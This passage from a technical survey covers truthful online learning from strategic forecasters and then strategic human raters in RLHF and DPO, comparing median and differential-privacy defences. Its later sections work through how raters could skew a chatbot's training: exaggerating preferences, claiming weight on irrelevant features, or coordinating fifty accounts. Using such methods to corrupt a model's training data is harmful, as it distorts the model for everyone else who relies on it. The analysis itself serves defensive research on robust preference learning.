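At the best learning rate η, this bound is three times the standard one. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 322, η is 0.014, and experts' reports stay within about 0.007 of their beliefs.

Even this probably overstates the harm. The last term assumes that every misreport hurts the best expert's score as much as possible. If her beliefs are the true probabilities, a misreport of γ worsens her score by only γ² per round on average. At γ = 0.019, that is less than 4 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with the 384 points in Frongillo and colleagues' bound.

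The proof covers yes-or-no events and the quadratic score. Frongillo and colleagues expect it to extend to other proper scores if a misreport always lowers the expert's expected score by at least a fixed multiple of the square of its size, and the score never changes too steeply. The logarithmic score fails the second requirement, because it falls without limit as a wrong forecast approaches certainty. They are less sure how γ would depend on the number of possible outcomes.

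### Selecting several experts at once

Many contests reward more than one forecaster. Kaggle's 2023 basketball contest, for example, paid the top eight. Sadeghi and Fazel study a learner that selects m of the N experts in each round to keep their average loss low. It adds noise to each expert's total loss and selects the m experts with the lowest noisy totals.

The argument about reports hardly changes when the learner selects m experts. An expert is now selected if she beats the mth-best rival rather than the best one. A different outcome changes each rival's total by at most 1, so it also changes the mth-highest total by at most 1. The bound on the distance between reports and beliefs is therefore the same for every m. Belief regret is of order √(T log(N/m)), so selecting more experts doesn't make the learner's task harder.

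A learner could instead treat each possible group of m experts as a single expert and run an existing truthful algorithm on the groups. But with 100 experts and groups of 5, the algorithm would have to handle about 75 million groups. The regret bound would also be larger by a factor of √m, because the algorithm does not use the fact that a group's loss is the average of its members' losses.

Sadeghi and Fazel also consider a learner that needs only one good expert in the group. For example, a computer with room for m files might load the files that m experts suggest its user will want next, and it succeeds if any suggestion is right. The group's value is 1 minus the product of its members' losses, so each additional expert adds less than the one before. Sadeghi and Fazel run m copies of an exactly truthful algorithm by Freeman and colleagues. The first copy picks an expert, the second picks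 one to complement her, and so on. Each expert's reward is linear in her own loss, with a slope she cannot affect, so honesty is exactly optimal for experts who care only about the next round.

This method can also select a group with a low average loss, but its regret bound is then about √m times the bound for added noise. When experts' contributions overlap, the learner competes with only a fraction of the best group's value, between 63 and 100 per cent depending on the overlap. No algorithm that examines a reasonable number of groups can guarantee a larger fraction.

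Sadeghi and Fazel compared the two methods on forecasts of 284 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. They selected 5 forecasters at a time from groups of 20 or 100 and found similar regret for both methods. But the experiment provides little evidence about strategic behaviour. They treated the submitted forecasts as beliefs, although FiveThirtyEight ranked the forecasters publicly and some may already have been exaggerating. They simulated lies under the method with added noise by moving each forecast a random amount within the theoretical limit on misreporting. With the noise scale from their theorem, this limit is about 0.16 for 20 forecasters and 0.26 for 100. Random errors partly cancel out, but lies would not if the forecasters all had a reason to shade their reports in the same direction.

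### What the proof assumes about experts

All these results require the learner to observe the outcome, so they do not cover raters. A forecast about 2040 also cannot affect anyone's score until then. In addition, the expert must be unable to influence the event. For example, a pollster whose forecast changes turnout might prefer to report a forecast that helps bring about the result it predicts.

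The strongest assumption is that each expert believes the events are independent. Suppose Ann thinks 1,000 elections will all go the same way, with each result equally likely, because the polls share an error. Ben reports 0 every time, η is 0.01, and Ann wants the learner to select her at the end. The table gives her chances under Multiplicative Weights.

| Ann's report in every election | Chance if all the events happen | Chance if none happen | Average |
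|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (her belief) | 99.9% | 8% | 54% |
| 0.16 | 95% | 44% | 69% |

If all the events happen, Ben does so badly that Ann can safely give up many points. If none happen, she needs every point she can get. She therefore moves her reports far towards 0. If she thought the events were independent, the theorem would guarantee reports within 0.04 of her belief. She could then infer almost nothing about her final standing from one outcome, so that outcome could not change the value of a point by much.

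Witkowski and colleagues make a similar assumption, belief independence, which requires that information about one event not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. This often fails in practice. A football team that does better than expected in September will probably do so again in October, and a forecaster who learns from the first result violates the assumption. Frongillo and colleagues go further and assume that beliefs never change, even when an expert sees what her rivals report.

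Komiyama and colleagues point out that a guarantee under belief independence is stronger than one for experts who model only the outcomes. Under belief independence, Ann may think her rivals know something about the current event. She might expect Ben to report a high probability if the event is going to happen and a low one if not. The argument for Multiplicative Weights still works. Ben's score for the round lies between 0 and 1 whatever he reports, so his knowledge cannot change the value of Ann's points by more than the factor already allowed.

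It matters more if Ben reacts to what Ann does. The theorem assumes the rivals' future reports are fixed, so it does not cover someone who gives up after a run of bad luck or copies the current leader. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that their result extends to experts who react to each other, but it cannot extend to every possible reaction. If Ben would stop trying as soon as Ann reported more than 0.9, she could have good reason to report 0.91 whatever she believed. A more general theorem would have to exclude such reactions, perhaps on the grounds that Ben has nothing to gain from them.

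Finally, the expert must care only about whether the learner selects her. If a group shares beliefs and wants the learner to pick any one of its members, the same calculation still keeps each member's report within about η of her belief. But if Ann pays Ben to help her win, he wants a low score, so he reports 0 when he believes 0.7.

Experts may also care about the forecast itself. Suppose an expert wants the learner to announce high probabilities, perhaps because she supports the candidate whose chances are being forecast. Suppose also that, when the learner adopts her report, she values moving it from 0 to 1 as much as one future selection. With ten roughly equal experts, η = 0.0048 and 10,000 selections left, she exaggerates by only about 0.01, because exaggerating more would hurt her chances of being selected later. With 230 selections left, she exaggerates by 0.5 if her belief is at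 most 0.5. In the last 100 rounds she reports 1 whatever she believes.

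## What exact truthfulness costs in regret

Under Multiplicative Weights, an expert shades her report because a point may be worth more to her if the event happens than if it doesn't. A low learning rate makes the two values nearly equal. A lottery can make them exactly equal, so she has no reason to shade her report, but it adds much more noise to the learner's choices.

### A lottery for every event

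Witkowski and colleagues designed such a lottery for forecasting contests with a single prize. They called it ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecast. After each event, the organiser awards one point to one of the N forecasters, chosen at random. Each forecaster gets the point with probability

(1/N) × (1 + her score − the average score of the others)

where the score is the quadratic one. Whoever has the most points at the end wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

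In the earlier contest between Alice, Bob and Charlie, the highest score won, so Alice could win only by lying. Under ELF, her chance of winning is 0.387 if she is honest and 0.303 if she reports 1.

Honest reporting is always best for a forecaster who believes the events are independent. For any one event, with everything else held fixed, let A be her chance of winning the contest if she gets the event's point, and B her average chance if a rival gets it. Raising her score by a small amount s raises her chance of getting the point by s/N and lowers her rivals' combined chance by the same amount, so her chance of winning rises by (s/N) × (A − B). A and B depend only on the other events, so she believes they are the same whether or not this one happens. She therefore does best to maximise her expected score, and because the score is proper, she does that by reporting her belief.

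This argument does not require each report to have little influence. With two forecasters and one event, a forecaster who raises her score from 0 to 1 raises her chance of winning by 0.5, yet neither forecaster can gain by lying. ELF also violates pure differential privacy, because a forecaster who scores 0 when everyone else scores 1 has no chance of getting the point.

### Sad points

A learner can turn any such contest into an online algorithm by rerunning it in each round on all past events and following the winner. This can fail badly with ELF. Suppose that in each round one of two experts has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0, and they swap every round. ELF's formula then gives each point to the better expert with certainty, so the lottery adds no noise. Komiyama and colleagues calculate that the learner's regret is T/4, or 2,500 in 10,000 rounds. Freeman and colleagues had already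 proposed a version of the formula that always keeps some noise, but they did not analyse its regret.

Komiyama and colleagues' own algorithm, FPL-ELF, was the first with a proof of both exact truthfulness for forward-looking experts and regret that grows more slowly than T. It awards "sad" points, which count against an expert. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. For each past round, it draws one expert at random as the candidate.
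2. It gives the candidate a sad point with probability 1/2 + (her loss in that round)/4. Nobody else can get a sad point for that round.
3. It selects the expert with the fewest sad points, using a tiny random number to break ties.

A higher loss makes an expert more likely to get a sad point in a case where nobody would otherwise have got one. How much the point hurts her chance of selection depends only on the other rounds. She therefore wants the lowest possible expected loss, whichever future selection she cares about, so any proper loss with values between 0 and 1 makes honesty strictly best.

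The learner discards all the points after each selection and draws them again. If it kept them, an expert who was 12 points behind with 10 rounds left could not catch up no matter what she reported, so she would have no reason to be honest. Redrawing always leaves some chance that all the experts are tied on points from past rounds.

FPL-ELF is a form of Follow the Perturbed Leader. In any past round, an expert gets a sad point with probability (1/N) × (1/2 + loss/4). If W is 1 when she gets the point and 0 otherwise, then the expected value of 4N × W − 2 is her loss. The expert with the fewest sad points therefore has the lowest total loss after the learner adds zero-mean noise. Unlike Laplace or Gumbel noise, this noise depends on the losses and grows with the number of rounds.

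The regret proof uses a version of the algorithm that keeps its old draws, and bounds how often the leader changes. Keeping the draws does not change the expected regret, because honest reports of fixed beliefs produce losses that are fixed in advance. Under sad points, a leader can lose her lead only in a round where she is the candidate, which happens with probability 1/N. If points were good, she could lose it whenever any of her N − 1 rivals got one.

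FPL-ELF also provides some privacy, although its truthfulness doesn't depend on it. Changing one past report changes the probability that its author gets a sad point for that round by a factor of at most 1.5, so each selection is private at ε = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The probability that the change affects who gets the point is at most 1/(4N), so with 10 experts, one past report cannot change any selection probability by more than 0.025.

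### The cost of using one loss at a time

When T is at least N, Komiyama and colleagues prove a regret of order

√(TN) log T

compared with √(T log N) for honest experts. The factor of √N arises because the learner uses only the candidate's loss from each past round and ignores the other N − 1. With 10 experts, the noise in an expert's total has a standard deviation of about 900 after 10,000 rounds, whereas Multiplicative Weights at its best learning rate is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 85. An expert who is 100 points ahead of a rival has the better noisy total only about 53 per cent of the time.

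Suppose the best of 10 experts has a loss of 0.1 in every round and each of the others has a loss of 0.3. Over 10,000 rounds, FPL-ELF's regret is roughly 1,000. Multiplicative Weights has a regret of about 150 at a learning rate of 0.015 and about 480 at 0.0048, the rate for strategic experts based on Frongillo and colleagues' regret bound.

FPL-ELF probably performs much better than its proven bound. One term of the bound is 16√(TN log N), or about 7,700 of the 10,000 points available, and the constants in the other term are in the hundreds. Komiyama and colleagues believe that a better proof would remove the factor of log T.

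They also conjecture that every exactly truthful algorithm for forward-looking experts has belief regret of at least order √(TN). This is unproved, so an exactly truthful algorithm with lower regret may exist.

Exact truthfulness requires much less regret if experts care only about the next selection. In that case, Freeman and colleagues achieve regret of order √(T log N) by making each expert's probability of being selected next a linear function of her latest loss. The method does not extend to experts who also care about later selections, because the learner multiplies updates across rounds, and the product is no longer linear.

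### When the learner sees only one report

In the bandit setting, Komiyama and colleagues reserve some rounds for exploration. In these rounds, the learner selects an expert uniformly at random and records her loss. In all other rounds, it runs the lottery on the recorded losses alone. The regret is of order

T^(2/3) N^(1/3) log T

With N = 10 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, the recommended share of exploration rounds is one in ten, so exploration alone could add 1,000 points of regret. Without strategic behaviour, the best possible regret is of order √(TN), which is about 316 here.

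*Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) comes close to that rate with an algorithm that is exactly truthful for experts who care only about the next selection. The algorithm keeps each update linear and slightly reduces the recorded losses to correct for the error that linearity introduces.

A learner with forward-looking experts can also reduce its regret by buying a report from one extra, randomly chosen expert in each round and using her as the candidate. According to Komiyama and colleagues, this restores the regret of order √(TN) log T while only doubling the payments.

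### Why each expert cannot have her own lottery

The learner could use all N losses if it held a separate lottery for each expert in every past round. With 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise would fall from about 900 to about 200. The regret would also lose its factor of √N if the experts were honest. But Komiyama and colleagues prove that this version is not exactly truthful.

In their counterexample, two experts, here called Ann and Ben, forecast two events, and Ann wants the learner to select her afterwards. She gives each event a probability of 0.5. She expects Ben to report 1 for the first event and to predict the second perfectly. Avoiding a sad point puts Ann ahead instead of level if Ben gets one for the first event, and level instead of behind if he doesn't.

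Ann expects to lose ground on the second event, so moving from level to ahead raises her chance of selection more (by 0.39) than moving from behind to level does (by 0.36). Ben reported 1, so he is more likely to get a sad point if the first event doesn't happen. A low loss is therefore worth more to Ann in that case, and she moves her report slightly towards 0. With the quadratic loss, her best report is about 0.495.

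FPL-ELF avoids this because at most one expert can get a sad point in each round. If Ann gets one, Ben does not, so how much it hurts her doesn't depend on his luck in that round.

### Regret under each guarantee

The last column of the table gives the regret for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, without constants. The privacy result is Agarwal and Singh's bound for losses fixed in advance.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Order of regret | Example |
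|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret only | Experts report their beliefs | √(T log N) | 152 |
| Reports close to beliefs | Experts look ahead and think events are independent; quadratic loss; yes-or-no events | √(T log N) | 152 |
| Exact truthfulness for the next selection | Experts care only about the next selection | √(T log N) | 152 |
| Exact truthfulness for all later selections | Experts look ahead and think events are independent; any proper loss from 0 to 1 | √(TN) log T | 2,910 |
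| The same, in the bandit setting | As above, but the learner sees only the selected expert's report | T^(2/3) N^(1/3) log T | 9,210 |
| Privacy for the whole sequence, ε = 1 | None about motives, but regret is relative to reports | √(T log N) + N log N log²T/ε | 2,100 |

The constants can change the picture considerably. For reports close to beliefs, Frongillo and colleagues' full bound was 960.

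### How many events a contest needs

For a contest with one prize, the organiser cares less about regret than about finding a good forecaster. Frongillo and colleagues define a forecaster's accuracy as 1 minus the average squared distance between her beliefs and the true probabilities. They ask how many events a contest needs so that, with a given probability, the winner's accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best forecaster's. For a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the proven bounds are as follows.

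| Method | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| Multiplicative Weights, with strategic forecasters | 120,000 | 166,000 |
| ELF, original bound | 107,000 | 17.6 million |
| ELF, Frongillo and colleagues' bound | 30,000 | 444,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues improved the bound for ELF by using the fact that no forecaster gets any one point with a probability above 2/N, so a forecaster's total varies much less than the original proof allowed for. Their bound grows with N log N, while the bound for Multiplicative Weights grows with log N. ELF, which is exactly truthful, still has the smaller bound for up to 37 forecasters.

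These are upper limits on the number of events needed, and the actual number may be much smaller. Suppose one forecaster is exactly 0.1 more accurate than each of her rivals, who are all as good as one another. By a rough calculation, ELF picks her 95 per cent of the time after about 10,000 events with 10 forecasters and about 180,000 with 100. Multiplicative Weights, at the learning rate of 0.0025 used for the bounds in the table, needs about 21,000 events with 10 forecasters and about 30,000 with 100.

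That learning rate is lower than necessary. Frongillo and colleagues chose it because their proof bounds misreports by 4η, but the calculation in the previous section tightens that bound to about η/2. With the tighter bound, their argument works at a rate of 0.02, and the regret bounds fall to about 15,000 and 21,000 events. Both are below ELF's, so the exact mechanism's apparent advantage with 10 forecasters comes from the loose bound on misreports in the other mechanism's proof.

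ELF's dependence on N, however, comes from the mechanism itself and not only from the proof. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster among many who are completely wrong about every event. She gets each point with probability only 2/N, and each rival with probability almost 1/N. For large N, the organiser needs more than (N/4) log N events to be reasonably sure that no rival gets more points than she does. If the organiser instead chose the forecaster with the highest total score, she would win after one event. The same limit applies to any truthful mechanism that treats forecasters alike, awards one point per event independently and picks whoever has the most points.

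A margin of 0.1 is also lenient, because a forecaster whose probabilities are wrong by 0.3 on every event is still within 0.1 of a perfect one. For a margin of 0.01, every bound in the table is 100 times larger, while even March Mania 2017 had the equivalent of only 2,278 events.

### When exactness is worth its price

The main practical argument for exact truthfulness is that it saves forecasters the effort of modeling their rivals, which they might have reason to do in an approximately truthful contest.

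An organiser who uses Multiplicative Weights can make such modelling less worthwhile by lowering the learning rate, but halving the rate doubles the number of events needed. With 100 forecasters, he could lower the rate from 0.0025 to about 0.0009 before the bound for Multiplicative Weights reached ELF's 444,000 events. A forecaster's best report would then be within 0.0005 of her belief, and she would have little reason to look for the correction, provided she understood how small it was. In large contests, the effort saved by exact truthfulness therefore seems unlikely to justify the extra events.

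Some ordinary contests may need neither method. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) studies contests in which the highest total score wins, and finds that two forecasters will be approximately truthful if both think they could win and are uncertain enough about the result. According to the paper, this should apply when the number of events is not too large, as in geopolitical tournaments. Uncertainty about the other events then acts much like added noise.

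Luck in the outcomes can also create the incentive to lie, as it did for Alice. *WOMAC* (2025), a more recent paper on prediction contests, describes an ideal contest that avoids this luck by scoring forecasts against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. Alice would win such a contest by reporting 0.5. Real organisers do not know the true probabilities, so they still have to deal with luck.

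The case for exact truthfulness is stronger when there are few experts and many rounds, or when the approximate guarantee has no proof. Komiyama and colleagues' result covers events with more than two possible outcomes and any proper loss whose values lie between 0 and 1.

However, ELF is exactly truthful only if experts believe that events are independent. In the previous section's example, Ann thought that 1,000 elections would all go the same way, and reporting 0.16 instead of 0.5 raised her chance of selection under Multiplicative Weights by 15 percentage points. Under ELF, the same belief lets her raise her chance of winning from 50 to about 74 per cent by reporting 0.04, so she gains more than under Multiplicative Weights, and does so with a less truthful report.

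## How much protection a learner of human preferences gets

ELF and Multiplicative Weights both reward forecasters for being right. Only part of the theory applies when a company trains a chatbot on raters' preferences, because no later event shows which raters were right.

The reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of how raters compare answers. A rater who assigns rewards r(A) and r(B) to two answers picks A with probability

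e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

If answer A's reward is higher by 0.5, a rater picks A 62 per cent of the time. She can therefore exaggerate her preference by being too consistent. If she picks A every time, the developer will estimate a much stronger preference than she has. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot to favour the preferred answer in each pair.

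### What carries over from experts

Experts' reports stay close to their beliefs because a proper loss penalises a large lie by more than the lie can gain. Raters face no such penalty, so a small gain from lying doesn't imply a small lie. Under the exponential mechanism with ε = 0.1, Rosa gains 0.0075 by naming "balanced" instead of "silent". Halving ε halves that gain, but "balanced" is still her best report. Honesty becomes best for her only when ε falls to about 0.0075. At that level the mechanism is so random that "silent", the choice of 140 raters in 1,000, wins one time in seven.

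A developer can try to find an outcome to score raters against. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use customers' experience. In each round, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the developer trains the chatbot on a weighted average of their reports. Customers then use the chatbot, which settles which answer was better, and the developer multiplies each rater's weight by

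1 − α × (her average squared error)

where α sets how much errors count. The paper proves that raters who want the largest total weight over all rounds do best to be honest, and that regret is of order √T. With a plain average or median of the reports, regret can grow in proportion to T, because neither method learns which raters are accurate.

A rater's influence, though, depends on her weight relative to the other raters'. If she wants a larger share, she has a reason to shade her reports slightly, as experts do under Multiplicative Weights. The proof also assumes that a rater's own preference is her estimate of what customers will prefer. If she likes blunt answers but expects customers to like tactful ones, she does best to favour the tactful ones. She is then forecasting other people's preferences instead of reporting her own, and the customers may have their own reasons to misreport.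 Hao and Duan (2026) rely instead on physical evidence, such as road sensors, and say that generic crowdsourcing tasks have no such check.

The same paper cites studies in which many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave false answers to screening questions to get better-paid work. People like these often rate chatbots, but the workers in the studies lied to get a job, not to change a model's behavior, so this is only indirect evidence about manipulation of RLHF. Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations use randomly generated preferences, so they don't provide direct evidence either.

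Only the limit on gains from lying carries over to raters in general, since its proof never needs an event to score reports against.

### How one rater can change the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study what raters can do when they care about the chatbot's final behaviour. In their model, each of k raters makes n comparisons. Every answer has d measurable features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of them. A rater lies by choosing false weights and comparing answers according to them. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest average utility across raters.

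This is open to manipulation. Suppose, for example, that the features are directness and warmth. Dana cares only about directness and Sam only about warmth, and the chatbot can have one of two styles.

| Style | Directness | Warmth | Dana's utility | Sam's utility | Total if both are honest | Total if Dana claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
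| Direct | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the raters report honestly, the developer chooses the mixed style. If Dana claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness, the direct style has the higher reported total, and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. If Sam instead cares about both features equally, Dana can make herself look like the worst-off rater under the mixed style, and the developer switches to the direct one.

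In the paper's example of a single rater ruining the result, 999 of 1,000 raters mildly prefer answers with a certain feature. The last rater cares only about a second feature, which is almost absent from every answer. One answer has a trace of it, along with a large amount of a third feature that nobody cares about. She claims to care about the third feature as strongly as the model allows. Her claim outweighs the preferences of the other 999 raters combined, so the developer picks that answer. She gains almost no utility, and the others lose nearly all of theirs.

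This works only if the 999 preferences are very weak. Each has 1/999 of the largest weight a rater may report, so each of these raters loses only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper defines welfare as the average of the raters' utilities, but its proof uses their sum, which makes the loss look larger. One rater can overrule many who hardly care, but she could not overrule 999 people with strong preferences in this way.

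### The price of exact truthfulness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, an exactly truthful method achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average utility, however many comparisons each rater makes.

The proof treats an election as a special case of RLHF, with one prompt and one possible answer per candidate. Any truthful RLHF method is then a truthful voting rule, so by Gibbard's theorem it must be a lottery over rules that either depend on only one voter or allow only two outcomes. Suppose each of 1,000 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anybody else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99. If the developer follows one rater, average utility is about 0.001. Rules limited to two outcomes do no better when there are thousands of possible answers, because they rarely include the shared second choice.

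The result depends on having many possible answers. With only three behaviours, a developer who picks one uniformly at random gives people no incentive to misreport their preferences and gets at least a third of the best average utility in expectation.

The loss also disappears if the developer tolerates raters gaining a little by lying. Suppose raters could report their utilities directly and the developer used the exponential mechanism, scoring each answer by its total utility. The compromise would score 990 and each favourite about 1. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism would pick the compromise almost every time, even among 5,000 answers, and no rater could gain more than 0.025 by lying.

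### A median instead of noise

Kleine Buening and colleagues take a different route. They assume that the developer can set each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently, so that every combination of directness and warmth, for example, is possible. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' weights. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
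3. The developer chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in the range.

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. A positive median means the chatbot should have as much of the feature as possible, and a negative one means as little as possible. Only the sign of a rater's weight matters, so exaggeration doesn't help her. Claiming the opposite sign can only push the feature away from what she wants, so the method is exactly truthful.

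In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. A rater who slightly likes warmth might appear to dislike it by chance, and she can reduce this risk by exaggerating. The paper proves that lying gains her at most an amount of order

κ × √(d/n)

apart from a logarithmic term. Here κ measures how badly her comparisons cover the behaviours the chatbot might adopt. It is large if she has rarely compared answers that differ in some feature. With 10 features and 200 comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is 0.22, and it takes 20,000 comparisons each to reduce this to 0.022.

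The median method resists manipulation differently from differential privacy, which adds noise that weakens every report, honest or not. Under the median, a single rater can determine a feature's weight if the others are evenly split, but reporting honestly is still her best strategy. Extra comparisons from the same rater make the median method more truthful, because the developer can estimate her weights more precisely, but they weaken her combined guarantee when differential privacy protects each comparison separately.

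The median offers less protection against groups. Suppose three raters decide on two features, each between −1 and 1.

| Rater | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −0.1 |
| Ben | −0.1 | 1 |
| Cal | −1 | −1 |

If Ann and Ben are honest, their favourite features both lose by two votes to one and are set to −1, so Ann and Ben get −0.9 each. If they agree to support each other's favourite, both features win and they get 0.9 each. Neither could gain by lying without the other.

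The method's accuracy is also less certain than the paper suggests. The bound on lost average utility is of order

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a coverage factor in the second term. For 1,000 raters and 10 features, the first term is 0.1. To make the second just as small, each rater would need to make a billion comparisons. That factor of k may come from a loose proof, but as it stands the bound is useless for any realistic number of comparisons.

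The first term covers the difference between the median weight and the average weight. According to the proof, which assumes that raters' weights are independent draws from a thin-tailed distribution, the median and the average converge as the number of raters grows. This is false for lopsided distributions. Suppose 60 per cent of raters have a weight of 0.1 on some feature, and 40 per cent have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the chatbot gets as much of the feature as possible and average utility is −0.34. Setting the feature to its minimum would give +0.34, and adding more raters with the same mix of preferences does not change this.

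The assumption that every combination of features is possible often fails too. A chatbot cannot be balanced, opinionated and silent on the same question, so the truthfulness proof does not cover the vote Rosa faces.

### One comparison, one rater or fifty accounts

Suppose 1,000 raters each make 200 comparisons, and the company trains its chatbot with a guarantee of ε = 0.1. The limit on a rater's gain from lying depends on what the guarantee protects. The table gives this limit on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1 more than the worst.

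| What ε = 0.1 protects | One false comparison | One rater who lies in all 200 | 50 coordinated accounts with 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 0.05 | over 0.99999999 | effectively 1 |
| Everything one rater submits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.987 |
| Everything 50 raters submit | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first row offers almost no protection against the most obvious threat, a rater who lies consistently. The second protects against such a rater but not against someone who controls 50 accounts. If the company protects one comparison at a time, it needs an ε of 0.0005 per comparison to reach the second row's guarantee and 0.00001 to reach the third's.

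Most research on private preference learning protects a smaller unit than this and uses a larger ε. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applied label privacy to comparisons. Label privacy treats the prompts and answers as public and protects only the rater's choice between two answers. This suits the study of lying, because a rater normally controls only that choice. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, test mainly ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 for a single choice, which limit the gain from one false choice to 0.24 and 0.46 respectively. A rater with 200 comparisons has a combined ε of 100 or 200.

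*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all of a rater's choices together, which is the right unit for a rater with one account. But it tests ε = 3 and ε = 8, for which the limits are 0.905 and 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.999 is almost no protection, even if an ε of 8 is useful for keeping data confidential. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests values of ε from 1 to 10, but the unit it protects is a single training example.

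These limits describe the worst case, and a rater's actual influence may be much smaller. Ordinary DPO has no privacy guarantee, yet one choice among 161,000 probably has little effect on a chatbot's behaviour. Similarly, an ε of 8 leaves a large effect possible but does not show that one exists. A company could estimate a rater's actual influence by retraining the model with her answers changed and comparing the results, but this would test only the false answers it tried.

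Jiang and colleagues measured a related quantity, how much a trained model reveals about individual choices, by trying to guess raters' choices from the model's preferences between answers. Training with ordinary DPO improved the guesses by 9.8 percentage points more on pairs used in training than on new pairs from the same dataset. With label privacy at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points. However, their method shows that hiding a choice does not necessarily limit what it can achieve.

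### How private training treats a lie

In DPO, each comparison pushes the model towards the answer the rater chose. The push has a strength between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5 when training begins. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the push would have gone the other way. PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces each push with a random one. At ε = 0.5, the first push has a strength of 2.04 and a 62 per cent chance of going towards the chosen answer; otherwise it goes the other way. On average, the push is still 0.5 towards the chosen answer.

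This is randomised response, with each push made stronger to offset those in the wrong direction. It hides the rater's choice because either choice could have produced either push. But the average push is unchanged, so a lie has the same average effect on that training step as it would without the randomisation. Likewise, when a company uses the Laplace mechanism to publish an average rating, a lie moves the expected result by 0.001 with or without the noise.

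Noise therefore helps most when a small change could change a decision, as in Rosa's vote. When the outcome changes smoothly with each report, a liar's expected gain may be about the same with or without noise. The gain is small because many other people also submitted reports, not because the training is private.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Jiang and colleagues trained models with about 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of 161,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. They counted how often training had shifted each model towards the answer people preferred in new pairs. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. For Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary DPO scored 64.8 per cent, while PrivDPO scored 63.6 per cent at ε = 1 and 59.4 per cent at ε = 0.5. PrivDPO thus kept about 92 per cent of the improvement over guessing at ε = 1, but only 64 per cent at ε = 0.5.

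GPT-4.1 also compared the trained models' answers. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's answers beat those of ordinary DPO between 40 and 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Most results come from a single training run, though accuracies varied by only about 1 percentage point across a few repeats.

Protecting the whole example, including the prompt and both answers, reduces accuracy much more. The standard method limits each example's effect on a training step and adds noise to all of the model's parameters. In Jiang and colleagues' test, this reduced accuracy from 64 to 55 per cent even at ε = 16. Chen, Tang and colleagues report that a better training algorithm improved alignment quality by up to 15 per cent over earlier private methods at ε between 2 and 5, but it still has to add noise to every parameter.

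At ε = 0.1, the level used for the company's vote, the noise may leave little information for a learner to use. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports a win rate of 53 per cent at that level, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary DPO. Some of this gap may come from the private method's more conservative treatment of uncertain rewards rather than the noise.

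| Study | Protected unit | ε | Limit on the gain | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | One choice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 53.0% win rate | 70.4% without privacy |
| The same | One choice | 0.5 | 0.24 | 55.4% win rate | 70.4% without privacy |
| The same | One choice | 2 | 0.76 | 60.7% win rate | 70.4% without privacy |
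| Jiang and colleagues | One choice | 0.5 | 0.24 | 59.4% accuracy | 64.8% without privacy |
| The same | One choice | 1 | 0.46 | 63.6% accuracy | 64.8% without privacy |
| Zhang and colleagues | One rater | 3 | 0.905 | 39% win rate | 50% would match the model before RLHF |
| The same | One rater | 8 | 0.999 | 63% win rate | 50% would match the model before RLHF |

The rows for Zhang and colleagues matter most for manipulation, because their method protects everything a rater submits. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with 1,800 raters making 50 comparisons each and GPT-4 judging the results. At ε = 3, the trained model lost to the version that had not learned from the raters. At ε = 8 it won, but the limit on how much a rater could gain by lying was too loose to be useful.

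Protecting a rater by randomising each of her choices separately gets harder as she makes more of them. For 50 choices to have a combined ε of 8, each must have an ε of 0.16, so the method records her true choice only 54 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error can grow with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, even though the developer has more data. Their alternative averages each rater's effect on the training step before adding noise, and its error bound falls as raters make more comparisons.

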